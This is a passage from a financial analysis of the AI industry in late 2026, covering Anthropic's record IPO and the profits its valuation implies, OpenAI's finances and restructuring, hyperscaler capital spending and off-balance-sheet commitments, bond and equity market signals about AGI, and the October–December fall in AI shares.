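It had little choice but to sign early, because it usually has to book capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The third quarter showed what happens when a lab books too little. If a lab books too much, it is left with excess capacity, as the telecom carriers were, except that computer chips lose value much faster than buried cable.

### The listing and the profits it assumes

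Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 it first proposed, and they began trading the next day. The sale raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in an initial public offering. Anthropic raised another $26 billion by selling shares privately at the same price to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC, according to The Tech Portal.

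Several of those buyers supply Anthropic with chips or computing, so part of their money will come back to them as sales. Lucent and Nortel did something similar in the 1990s when they lent telecom carriers the money to buy their equipment. Buying shares instead of lending shifts risk from the customer, which has nothing to repay, to the supplier, which has no claim to repayment if the customer fails. The $26 billion is about 3% of the $895 billion of commitments, so Anthropic has to find nearly all the money elsewhere.

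Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, gives the company's value as $1.5 trillion, while other reports give $1.1 trillion. The difference depends on which shares each figure includes, as a blog post, Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), explains. Anthropic has about 13.2 billion shares outstanding, worth $1.1 trillion. Staff hold options to buy 1.77 billion more at an average of $2.91 each, and will receive another 1.07 billion if they stay long enough. Including these brings the value to $1.3 trillion. Adding the 2.05 billion shares that Anthropic has set aside for future grants brings it to $1.5 trillion. The $1.3 trillion figure is the most useful for a buyer because it counts everyone who already has a claim on the profits.

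The formula for expected profit can also be used to calculate the profit that would justify the price. The next table assumes that investors require a return of 10% a year, that Anthropic makes no profit until the start date, and that profits then grow by 5% a year forever.

| Value today | Yearly profit if it starts now | If it starts in five years | If it starts in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
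| $1.1 trillion | $55 billion | $89 billion | $143 billion |
| $1.3 trillion | $65 billion | $105 billion | $169 billion |
| $1.5 trillion | $75 billion | $121 billion | $195 billion |

To earn the middle figure, $105 billion of profit a year starting in five years, Anthropic would need annual revenue of about $349 billion if it kept 30 cents of each dollar after tax. Its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) was $81 billion at the end of October, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*. Reaching $349 billion in five years would require growth of about 34% a year, and Anthropic grew much more than that in the third quarter alone.

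The margin is the harder part. To keep 30 cents of each dollar of revenue after the 21% American corporate tax, a company has to make 38 cents before tax. If computing still took 59 cents, 3 cents would be left for salaries and everything else. The price is therefore justified only if computing takes a much smaller share of revenue than it does now, either because the models become cheaper to run or because research stops using so much capacity. Customers would also have to keep paying similar prices in the meantime, despite competition. PitchBook reached a similar result by another method when it analysed Anthropic before the listing, at its May value of $965 billion. It estimated that this value required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin (what remains after the cost of serving customers) of 40% to 50%. It also estimated that the company would be worth 70%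 to 81% less with a gross margin below 35%.

A 10% return may also be too low for a company that has made an operating profit in only one quarter. At 15%, the $1.3 trillion would require $261 billion a year from the fifth year. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it doesn't expect to pay a dividend in the foreseeable future, so for now shareholders can make money only by selling their shares to someone who expects even more from the company.

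### What is known about OpenAI

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Its operating loss was $1.60 per dollar of revenue, slightly less than Anthropic's $1.76. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing and one of its main shareholders. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, and Cape Fear Advisors attributes the extra $40 billion or so to the same kind of revaluation that inflated Anthropic's net loss.

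The two companies' results diverged in 2026. OpenAI's first-quarter revenue was $5.7 billion, about $1 billion more than Anthropic's, but its adjusted margin was minus 122%, according to NDTV's *SpaceX And Anthropic Are Gearing Up For Their IPOs, Where Is OpenAI?*, which cites The Information. OpenAI therefore lost $1.22 per dollar of revenue, or about $7 billion. (NDTV mistakenly describes this as a loss per dollar spent.) Anthropic lost 35 cents per dollar in the same quarter. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, so OpenAI may have done better since then.

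Earlier this year, OpenAI raised its non-binding projection of computing spending through 2030 to around $750 billion, while Anthropic has $447.5 billion under contract over the same years. In late 2025, OpenAI was forecasting an operating loss of $74 billion in 2028, about three-quarters of that year's expected revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. Anthropic's internal projections at the time showed its first profit in 2028, but it had a profitable quarter two years earlier.

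OpenAI has also put off its listing. In September Sam Altman said that the company wouldn't go public in 2026 because of AI safety, and that even a 10% risk of AI causing human extinction by the end of the decade was "unacceptable". The company may also have had a financial reason. NDTV wrote in June that the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, reportedly doubted whether OpenAI was ready to list and could cover its computing costs. On 2 December Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI had raised about $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted from private investors, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and would list in 2027. A company that struggles to raise $20 billion privately would probably have struggled to sell shares to the public at the price it wanted, so the delay is weak evidence that safety outweighed money, though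 Altman may well have meant what he said.

### Contracts that tied AGI to profit

OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later ones. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit.

Limiting investors' returns to 100 times their investment makes no difference to most start-ups, but it matters a lot if AGI is worth what its builders say. Suppose an investor puts in $1 billion and has a 1% chance of getting back $500 billion and a 99% chance of getting nothing. Without the limit, the expected value is $5 billion. With it, the 1% chance pays only $100 billion, and the expected value falls to $1 billion, which returns the stake with no gain for the wait.

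Microsoft's contract with OpenAI defined AGI by profits of about $100 billion, a figure taken from this limit. A system could therefore outperform people at most work and still not count as AGI if it was too expensive to run at a profit. This protected Microsoft if OpenAI wanted to declare AGI to get out of the partnership. But the systems only had to be capable of earning that much, so OpenAI could base its claim on a forecast, which Microsoft could dispute.

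Both arrangements have ended. In May 2025 Altman told staff that capped returns had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many good companies competing. In October 2025 OpenAI gave its investors ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The non-profit received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. The Microsoft clause ended in April 2026.

Altman's explanation is hard to reconcile with the argument that AGI will bring very large profits. If competition keeps any one company from earning 100 times its investors' money, the old limit cost investors nothing and they had no reason to want it removed. Yet SoftBank made part of its investment conditional on the restructuring. Later investors faced lower limits than early ones and paid much higher prices, so a limit could matter to them even without a single dominant company.

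Anthropic limits its investors' control over the company but not their returns. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will choose a majority of the board, and the founders control most other votes. Anthropic calls this structure novel on the first page of its prospectus. Financial Express notes the company's warning that the structure could stop shareholders from selling to a buyer who offers more than the market price. A shareholder who thought Anthropic was spending too much on computing or safety could do little except sell.

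### What the companies cite for expecting more

Anthropic's prospectus predicts that AI will transform every industry, with an effect "greater than the impact of industrialization, electricity, semiconductors and the internet". Electricity is an awkward precedent for a company selling shares, because its users gained far more than the companies that supplied it. The case for expecting AI companies to profit more than electricity suppliers did rests on better models, fast-growing sales and AI that improves itself.

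Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* draws on tests by METR, which measure the longest tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how many hours they take a skilled person. Anthropic says that length doubles about every four months, and if this continues, AI could do work in 2027 that takes a person weeks. METR's results are better evidence than the companies' own because they come from outside the companies. But METR warned in May 2026 that its tests are unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, a length the best models had already reached, so nobody can check the latest part of the trend with much confidence.

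More capable AI also doesn't guarantee more profit for the lab that builds it. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower third quarter to users disliking several versions of Claude while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed people. If customers switch labs that easily, progress across the industry will benefit customers more than any one lab.

**Revenue growth.** By the end of September, the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much with it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. That is hard to explain unless the product is useful to them. Revenue growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its growth "may not be sustainable". October looked stronger, with the run rate rising by $10 billion, a pace that would add nearly 50% over a quarter.

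A run rate annualises a company's latest sales, so it exceeds the past year's revenue when the company is growing quickly. Altman said that OpenAI would finish 2025 with $20 billion of annualised revenue, but it booked $13.07 billion that year. Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 was about $9 billion, and it booked $4.59 billion. Neither company was lying, but an investor who took either run rate for the year's revenue would have overestimated it by half or more.

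AI that helps programmers also falls short of AGI, so its revenue shows only that businesses will pay for AI that does part of the work.

**AI doing AI research.** Anthropic wants its models to do more of the work of building the next ones, which it calls "closing the loop". Mowshowitz regards this as its core business plan. If the models write code and run experiments, each new model arrives sooner. A better model also earns more, and the money buys computing for the next one. In the formula for expected profit, this would raise Anthropic's chance of success and cut the years until AGI. It would also give the leading lab an advantage that grows by itself, which could help it keep prices up.

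Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's claims that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. By September, Claude was making more than 90% of contributions, according to the amended prospectus. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

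All of these claims come from Anthropic. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since a model can write a lot of code for an experiment that a person designed and that turns out to be useless. Anthropic's staff grew by about 170% in the year to September, to some 5,300 people, which suggests its work still needs people, though many of the new staff may work in sales or support. Research also needs chips for experiments, and Anthropic was short of those in the third quarter. Even if Anthropic closed the loop, OpenAI and Google could close theirs at about the same time, and nobody would gain a lasting lead.

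Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* treats the company's essays on AI building AI as marketing, and they probably do help to sell shares. But Anthropic also told investors that its models might improve faster than its safety measures, and it is considering a rule that people must review some research decisions, which would slow AI-driven research. A company that wanted only to raise its share price would have left that out if prospectus law had allowed it. Anthropic's claim that AI speeds up its coding is credible, but its claim that this will soon lead to AI building AI is a forecast by people who would profit from it.

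### What staff and founders stand to gain

The people making these forecasts have a large financial stake in them. At $83 a share, staff options at Anthropic were worth about $142 billion after the cost of exercising them, and the shares staff will receive if they stay were worth about $89 billion. Split equally among 5,300 employees, the total would be more than $43 million each. The actual split is certainly uneven, and some of the options may belong to people who have left.

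Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received about $18 million in 2025, including share awards. After the company's listing, each of its seven co-founders had a stake worth more than $18 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. A 1% rise in the share price therefore adds about ten times his 2025 pay to Amodei's wealth. He gains from anything that investors like, whether or not it brings AGI closer.

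Options also protect their owners from most of the risk that share buyers take. If the shares fell by 90%, from $83 to $8.30, an employee with an average option could still buy at $2.91 and make $5.39 a share. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, while the founders have to wait up to a year to sell more than they sold in the offering. Many staff can become rich if investors just keep believing in AGI for another six months.

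The founders, however, each sold about 3.4 million shares, worth $280 million, which is less than 2% of their holdings. The rest will be worth a great deal only if the company does well for years. Anthropic is also matching staff donations, and 5% of its shares will go to a public benefit fund, according to Kahawatungu.

OpenAI's staff have owned uncapped ordinary shares since the restructuring of 2025, so they have the same reason to hope for a high price. They can't yet sell those shares on a stock market. Delaying the listing makes them wait longer to do so, and they may get less money if AI shares stay down.

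## The hyperscalers and what their spending assumes

AI labs rent most of their computing, so other companies must first buy the chips and construct the buildings. These are usually hyperscalers such as Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Alphabet, which owns Google. Meta builds on the same scale, mostly for its own products. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) takes the five companies' capital expenditure (capex) from their accounts, and the 2026 forecasts from managers' statements or, for Microsoft, analysts' estimates. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives four of the companies' forecasts as of October.

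| Capex, $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, spring forecast | 2026, October forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | (65) |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | about 795 |

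The October total uses the middle of each range and leaves Oracle's forecast unchanged. Figures up to 2025 are for financial years that end in June for Microsoft and in May for Oracle. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because other companies were late delivering capacity to it, so the cut doesn't mean its managers had become less willing to spend.

Some of this money has little to do with AI. Amazon's capex, for example, also pays for warehouses. And some of the increase comes from higher prices rather than more computing. Meta raised its forecast by $10 billion in April partly because components had become more expensive.

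### From spending to expected productivity

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at the investment firm Point72, reason that a company keeps buying equipment until another dollar's worth would no longer cover its cost. They assume that investors in AI require a 15% return and that equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, so a dollar of equipment has to earn 40 cents a year to cover its cost. If companies suddenly buy several times as much equipment while that annual cost stays the same, their managers must believe that equipment has become much more productive.

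In the Wachters' formula, the amount of equipment worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. They can therefore work backwards from spending:

- Before the boom, the five companies spent $155 billion a year, which the Wachters assume was just enough to replace the quarter of their equipment that wore out. They therefore owned $155 billion ÷ 0.25, or $620 billion of it.
- From 2024 to 2027 they spend $2,452 billion, including the Wachters' own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027.
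- Suppose productivity jumps by a factor of X. In the first year the companies replace what wore out and buy enough to own X times as much as before. In each of the next three years they replace a quarter of the larger amount.
- Total spending is then $620 billion × (0.25 + X − 1 + 0.75X). Setting this equal to $2,452 billion gives X = 2.69.

The companies would end up owning about $1.67 trillion of equipment. The yearly output of what the Wachters call the AI sector would rise from about $870 billion to $2.3 trillion. The 15% return cancels out because it applies both before and after the jump.

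The Wachters then suppose that a further jump of the same size has a 50% chance of arriving in 2029 and another 50% chance in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Chance | AI sector's share of the economy | Added to economic output | Yearly capex afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | None | 25% | 8% | 5% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | One | 50% | 19% | 20% | $1,186 billion |
| Singularity | Two | 25% | 39% | 58% | $3,192 billion |

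The chances are an assumption. The Wachters chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a jump will come.

The last column matters a great deal to chip sellers and data centre builders. In the moderate scenario, the managers were right about the first jump, but capex settles 42% below the 2026 forecast because the companies have caught up and only need to replace what wears out. A supplier who expects orders to stay at the 2026 level is counting on a second jump.

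The spending up to 2027 makes sense even for managers who expect far less output than AGI would bring. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described AI that works like a country of geniuses. The Wachters translate this into 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in total. That is 22 times the AI sector's output after the first jump, so reaching it would take about three more jumps.

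### What could break the calculation

Managers may be wrong. The same method would have shown that telecom managers in the late 1990s also expected a large jump in productivity. The Wachters mention the fibre boom and write that if the jump doesn't come this time, the build-out will be "the largest misallocation of capital in history".

The calculation's inputs are also uncertain. Nearly half of the $2,452 billion is the estimate for 2027, a year for which no company had given formal guidance. If capex in 2027 only matched the $755 billion forecast for 2026, the jump would be 2.4-fold instead of 2.7-fold. Buildings and power lines last much longer than chips, and if equipment and buildings together lost 15% of their value a year instead of 25%, the jump would be about 2.2-fold. But if companies expect enough market power to restrict supply, they will build less than the Wachters assume, and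 the jump they expect is larger than the calculated one.

Even the moderate scenario adds about 5% to output by 2030, while Acemoglu forecasts a gain of at most 0.66% in ten years. These corrections are small compared with that gap. Either the five companies are making a very expensive mistake or Acemoglu's figure is much too low, unless the companies are spending for some reason other than the new income they expect.

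### What one year's spending has to earn

A simpler calculation gives the revenue needed to pay for the equipment. If a company spends $755 billion and wants it back over five years with a 10% return, it needs $199 billion of cash a year. If 60 cents of each dollar of revenue is left after paying for electricity, staff and repairs, it needs revenue of about $330 billion a year. If 50 cents is left, it needs about $400 billion.

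| Case | Cash needed each year | Revenue at a 60% cash margin | Revenue at a 50% cash margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $199 billion | $332 billion | $398 billion |
| Equipment lasts four years | $238 billion | $397 billion | $476 billion |
| Investors require 15% | $225 billion | $375 billion | $450 billion |
| A third of the money buys buildings and power supply that last 20 years | $162 billion | $271 billion | $325 billion |
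| Only the $600 billion above 2022's capex counts as AI | $158 billion | $264 billion | $317 billion |

How long the equipment lasts is disputed. Assuming that it lasts longer raises a company's reported profit without bringing in any cash. Microsoft and Alphabet used to spread the cost of a server over four years in their accounts and now use six, which raised Microsoft's operating income by about $3.7 billion in the first year. Amazon also moved to six years, but in 2025 it went back to five for some equipment, citing the pace of progress in AI.

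The table covers a single year's spending. If the companies spent $755 billion every year, from the fifth year they would be paying for five years' worth of equipment at once. They would need about $1 trillion of cash and $1.7 trillion to $2 trillion of revenue a year. In the starting case of the worked estimate for AGI, AI companies receive $2 trillion a year for doing 10% of the world's paid work. So keeping capex at the 2026 level requires AI to earn about as much as in that starting case by the early 2030s, but doesn't require AI that can do most jobs.

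Other published estimates are of a similar size. The consultancy Bain calculated in 2025 that meeting the computing demand expected in 2030 would cost $500 billion a year, and that AI would need to bring in $2 trillion a year to sustain that spending. At the same ratio, $755 billion of capex would need about $3 trillion. Analysts at JPMorgan estimated that a 10% return on AI investment through 2030 would require only $650 billion a year in revenue. They assumed that this revenue would continue forever, which is generous because most of the investment goes to chips that wear out.

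AI revenue is harder to measure because cloud companies rarely report it separately. Microsoft said in early 2026 that its AI business had an annual revenue run rate of $37 billion, up 123% in a year. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had revenue of $46 billion in the third quarter, 39% more than a year earlier, an increase worth about $52 billion a year. By the method above, Amazon's 2025 capex requires $58 billion to $70 billion a year in new revenue, so AWS's growth was not far short of the requirement even if all of that capex went into AWS. The $220 billion that Amazon plans to spend in 2026 requires $97 billion to $116 billion a year, so AWS would have to add revenue about twice as fast.

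Adding the labs' sales to the clouds' sales counts some revenue twice, because the labs spend much of their revenue on computing from the clouds.

The hyperscalers can reply that customers have already signed contracts for much of the capacity. In early 2026, customers had promised Microsoft $627 billion, Oracle $553 billion and Google's cloud business $460 billion for future services. A large part of this comes from the AI labs. OpenAI's contract with Oracle is worth $300 billion, more than half of Oracle's total. The hyperscalers will collect this money only if their customers can pay, and OpenAI made a large operating loss in 2025.

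### Why each company spends more than it would alone

The Wachters acknowledge that a race can push spending above the level that makes sense for the companies as a group. They try to allow for this by repeating the calculation for each company as if it alone would survive. Amazon's spending then implies a twofold jump in productivity, Alphabet's a threefold one and Oracle's a sixfold one.

This leaves out companies that spend to protect business they already have. Suppose two search engines each earn $30 billion a year, and either can add AI for $10 billion a year. If only one adds it, that company takes $15 billion of profit from the other, leaving it with $35 billion and its rival with $15 billion. If both add it, each has $20 billion, which is $10 billion less than if neither had. Each company is better off adding AI whether or not its rival does. AI brings in no new money in this example,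 so the companies' spending alone doesn't show that they expect any.

Alphabet's managers admitted in October that AI answers and the Gemini chatbot did not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays Financial Times reporting. Google could lose users to ChatGPT if it didn't offer AI answers, so it is replacing a very profitable product with a less profitable one.

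In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of investing too little was "dramatically greater" than the risk of investing too much. In September 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that he thought the risk of spending too little was higher. Both men were defending their budgets, but their argument is sensible for a company whose existing business earns tens of billions of dollars a year.

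Waiting is also risky because memory chips and grid connections are in short supply. Customers have already booked nearly all the memory chips that AI systems will need in 2027 and 2028, and connecting to the power grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in parts of Europe, according to Key4biz's *Investimenti AI a oltre 1.000 miliardi di dollari nel 2027*, which summarises a report by the credit rating agency Moody's. A company that waits a year may be unable to buy what it needs. Companies therefore reserve chips, land and power before they know how much they will need, which makes the shortage worse for everyone else. Microsoft's promised payments on data-centre leases that hadn't started yet rose from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026.

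### Who pays

For years the hyperscalers paid for their data centres with cash from search, advertising, software and online shopping. But in the third quarter, free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) fell below zero at three of the four largest spenders, according to Finance.ua.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Capex | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion |
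| Alphabet | over $50 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | +$18.6 billion |

A year earlier, the first three had a combined free cash flow of $36.4 billion. Meta's free cash flow was negative for the first time since the company went public in 2012.

The first cuts were to share buybacks. Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion on them in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies' operating cash flow rose 24% from a year earlier to $498 billion, while their capex rose 93% to $497 billion.

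The five hyperscalers sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta plans to sell $95 billion with the support of the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Oracle, which takes in much less cash than the others, raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion from new shares in its last financial year, according to IT-Online. That $48 billion nearly equals the roughly $50 billion it had planned to spend on capex that year.

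Moody's expects the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, to spend more than $800 billion in 2026. In the year to June, they had $644 billion of operating cash left after paying dividends. Moody's doesn't think the companies are in trouble, and it believes most of the hyperscalers can borrow more. But it warns that if cash keeps falling behind investment, higher borrowing costs could eventually slow the spending, especially at the weaker companies.

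#### Promises that are not yet debts

These companies owe less in ordinary debt than in other commitments. Moody's counted about $770 billion of adjusted debt at the five hyperscalers in mid-2026 and $2.8 trillion of other commitments, most of which the debt figure excludes. About $1 trillion of these commitments were for data-centre leases that hadn't begun.

Under American accounting rules, a company records a lease as a liability only when it can start using the building. Until then, it discloses the commitment in a footnote. A developer with a hyperscaler's signature on a 15-year lease can use it to borrow from a bank, bond investors or a private credit fund to build the data centre, and the loan appears in the developer's accounts.

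Some companies prefer short leases because chips go out of date quickly. The developer's lenders then need some other assurance of repayment, so the tenant may guarantee what the building will be worth when the lease ends. Suppose a tenant leases a $10 billion data centre for four years and guarantees that it will be worth $8 billion at the end. If it is then worth only $5 billion, the tenant pays the $3 billion difference. Meta has given one such guarantee for $28 billion and records no liability for it, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). Any payment is likely to fall due when demand for computing is weak and the tenant's own business is suffering.

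The European Central Bank (ECB) put the off-balance-sheet commitments of large technology companies at more than $4 trillion in mid-2026, according to Infobae's *El BCE ve "paralelismos" entre el auge del endeudamiento de la IA* (2026). Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* gives a slightly higher total and lists the eight companies it covers, which include Nvidia, Broadcom and Anthropic as well as the hyperscalers. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion for seven of those companies. The totals cover different sets of companies, which probably explains much of the difference between them.

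Totals like these also count some money twice. If Anthropic promises Google $10 billion for computing and Google promises Broadcom $6 billion for the chips, the total is $16 billion, though Anthropic's customers have to supply only $10 billion. But Google would still owe Broadcom if Anthropic couldn't pay, so one company's failure to pay could hurt the next.

#### Suppliers who invest in their customers

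Chipmakers and cloud companies also invest in the labs and younger cloud companies that buy from them. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, counted more than $100 billion of such stakes, according to Protos. CoreWeave has also bought equipment with vendor finance, chiefly from Nvidia, and the amount grew more than twelvefold in 2025.

A cloud company that invests in an AI lab can get sales back from the lab, and it can also report a gain on its stake if other investors later pay more for the lab's shares. The ECB finds that such gains make up a growing share of the hyperscalers' profit growth. The foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge".

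The ECB compares the fast move to borrowing with the dot-com and subprime mortgage bubbles, without calling AI a bubble. Slok (2026), an economist at the investment firm Apollo, is less worried. He argues that much of the money this time comes from pension funds and insurers, which can wait 20 years to be repaid, whereas bank depositors can withdraw their money overnight. A data centre that lasts 20 years therefore suits these long-term investors. Apollo arranges this kind of lending, so it has an interest in the argument, but it is fair to say that investors who can wait are less likely to cause a panic.

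But only part of a data centre lasts 20 years. About two-thirds of the cost goes on chips and other computing equipment, according to an estimate the Wachters cite, and these may last five or six years. The ECB found that the companies' debts run longer than the useful life of much of what the borrowing pays for, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. Long-term lenders are less likely to start a panic, but they can still lose their money.

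### Do markets expect AGI?

If investors believed that AGI was close, prices well beyond the technology industry should reflect it. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish make this argument about interest rates in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People who expect to be much richer in 15 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and people who expect AI to kill them have no reason to save either. Both beliefs should raise real (after-inflation) interest rates. To check the link with growth, they estimated real rates across many countries by subtracting the inflation that forecasters expected from bond yields, and found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. In a 2023 essay, they had concluded from the low rates at the time that markets did not expect AI that would do either within 30 years.

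In the simplest theory of interest rates, the real rate equals people's impatience, say 1% a year, plus the growth they expect. If they expect the economy to grow by 2% a year, a 30-year bond yields 3%. If everyone is sure that AGI will raise growth to 10% after 15 years, the bond yields 7%. But if they think AGI has a one in five chance, it yields only about 3.5%. Even unlimited growth with AGI could not push that yield above about 3.7%, because the bond keeps its full value in the four cases out of five without AGI.

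The Wachters put the real yield on 30-year American government bonds at 2.7% in May 2026. That yield is hard to reconcile with near-certainty about AGI but compatible with a one in five chance, because nobody knows to within half a percentage point what the yield would ordinarily be. Real rates also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. The ECB attributes the recent rise in long-term bond yields to inflation from higher energy prices and to worries about government debt.

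Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi avoid some of this problem in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by examining American bond yields over short periods around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields should have risen if a new model had persuaded investors that AGI was nearer. On average, yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected bonds and company bonds all fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a standard model of how people save, the fall means that investors either lowered their forecasts of growth or came to think extreme outcomes, such as human extinction or limitless wealth, less likely.

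The study's results are hard to interpret because a release moves prices only if it differs from what investors expected. A good model that disappoints investors can lower yields even while they believe that AGI is coming. There were also few major releases in two years, and news about inflation or the Federal Reserve could easily have affected yields in the same weeks.

A more basic objection is that AGI might not raise interest rates much. Chow and his co-authors mostly use models in which everyone is alike and shares in the growth. But workers who expect AGI to take their wages would save more, which would push rates down. Uncertainty also lowers rates, and the Wachters include it in their model. If people are moderately averse to risk, the interest rate on a safe bond rises from 3.6% without AI to between 3.8% and 4.2% in their three scenarios. They add that faster growth would make government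 debt easier to repay, so investors might accept lower yields on government bonds. That could explain part of the fall that Andrews and Farboodi found, though it would not apply to company bonds.

Share prices seem to reflect more optimism. In May 2026, the shares in the S&P 500 index of large American companies paid a dividend of 1.06% of their price. If investors require a real return of about 8%, the formula for a growing stream of profit implies that they expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year, forever. The Wachters assume that AI has to supply this growth and calculate that there would have to be a 4% chance each year after 2030 of a 2.7-fold jump in productivity. The estimate is sensitive to how much companies return to shareholders and to the return investors require. Companies also return money through share buybacks, and if these added another 1.5% a year, the growth needed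 would fall to about 5.4% and the yearly chance to 3.2%. If investors required a lower return, the growth needed would be lower still.

Lenders have less to gain from AGI than shareholders do, since a bond pays at most the original loan plus interest. They have become more cautious about the hyperscalers. The ECB's president, Lagarde (2026), told members of the European Parliament in November that heavy bond sales had raised these companies' borrowing costs but had not significantly affected government bond yields. Hyperscalers now pay more to borrow than other companies with the same credit rating, especially on long-term debt. The ECB thinks this may mean investors find the ratings too generous.

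## The fall in AI shares, October to December 2026

On 6 October 2026, the S&P 500 and shares of the chipmaker Nvidia both closed at record highs. Nvidia was worth about $5.7 trillion around that time. By 20 November, it had lost almost half its value. Shares then recovered part of their losses but began falling again on 4 December.

### From the October record to 4 December

The trouble began with the neoclouds, younger companies that rent out AI computing. Investors had worried about their debts since October, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. On 3 November, Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and voters in many places backed limits on new data centres. Shares rose the next day. On 5 November, the S&P 500 lost 4.4%, its largest one-day fall since April 2025, and the Nasdaq Composite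 lost 5.5%, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*.

The worst week ended on Friday 20 November. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned that month, and Anthropic's shares began trading on the Thursday. The Nasdaq fell 10% over the week, from 25,136 on 13 November (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close mixed*, 2026) to 22,618 (La Nación, *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026*, 2026). Fakti (2026) gives the week's loss as 5.3%, but that was the loss on the Friday alone.

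Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November. Nvidia's shares rose 31% that day, and the S&P 500 had its best day since April 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. Most of the recovery lasted until 4 December, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. The Nasdaq then fell 2.4% and an index of chipmakers fell 6.4%, according to finanzen.at's *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026).

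| Close | S&P 500 | Below record | Nasdaq Composite | Below record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October record | about 7,820 | | about 27,600 | |
| 5 November | 7,354 | 6% | 24,315 | 12% |
| 13 November | 7,562 | 3% | 25,136 | 9% |
| 20 November | 6,910 | 12% | 22,618 | 18% |
| 27 November | 7,297 | 7% | 24,130 | 13% |
| 1 December | 7,404 | 5% | 24,800 | 10% |
| 4 December | 7,297 | 7% | 24,187 | 12% |

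The record levels are estimates based on the percentage falls in news reports. Even on 20 November the S&P 500 was slightly higher than at the start of the year, and the Nasdaq's 18% fall was much smaller than the 78% it lost after 2000.

### Anthropic's first two weeks of trading

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the $83 offering price, and closed at $97.17. They fell again the next day and did not rise in the rally that followed Huang's return. On 24 November they dropped as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). By 1 December they were back at $110.76, and on 3 December they were at about $120, 45% above the offering price.

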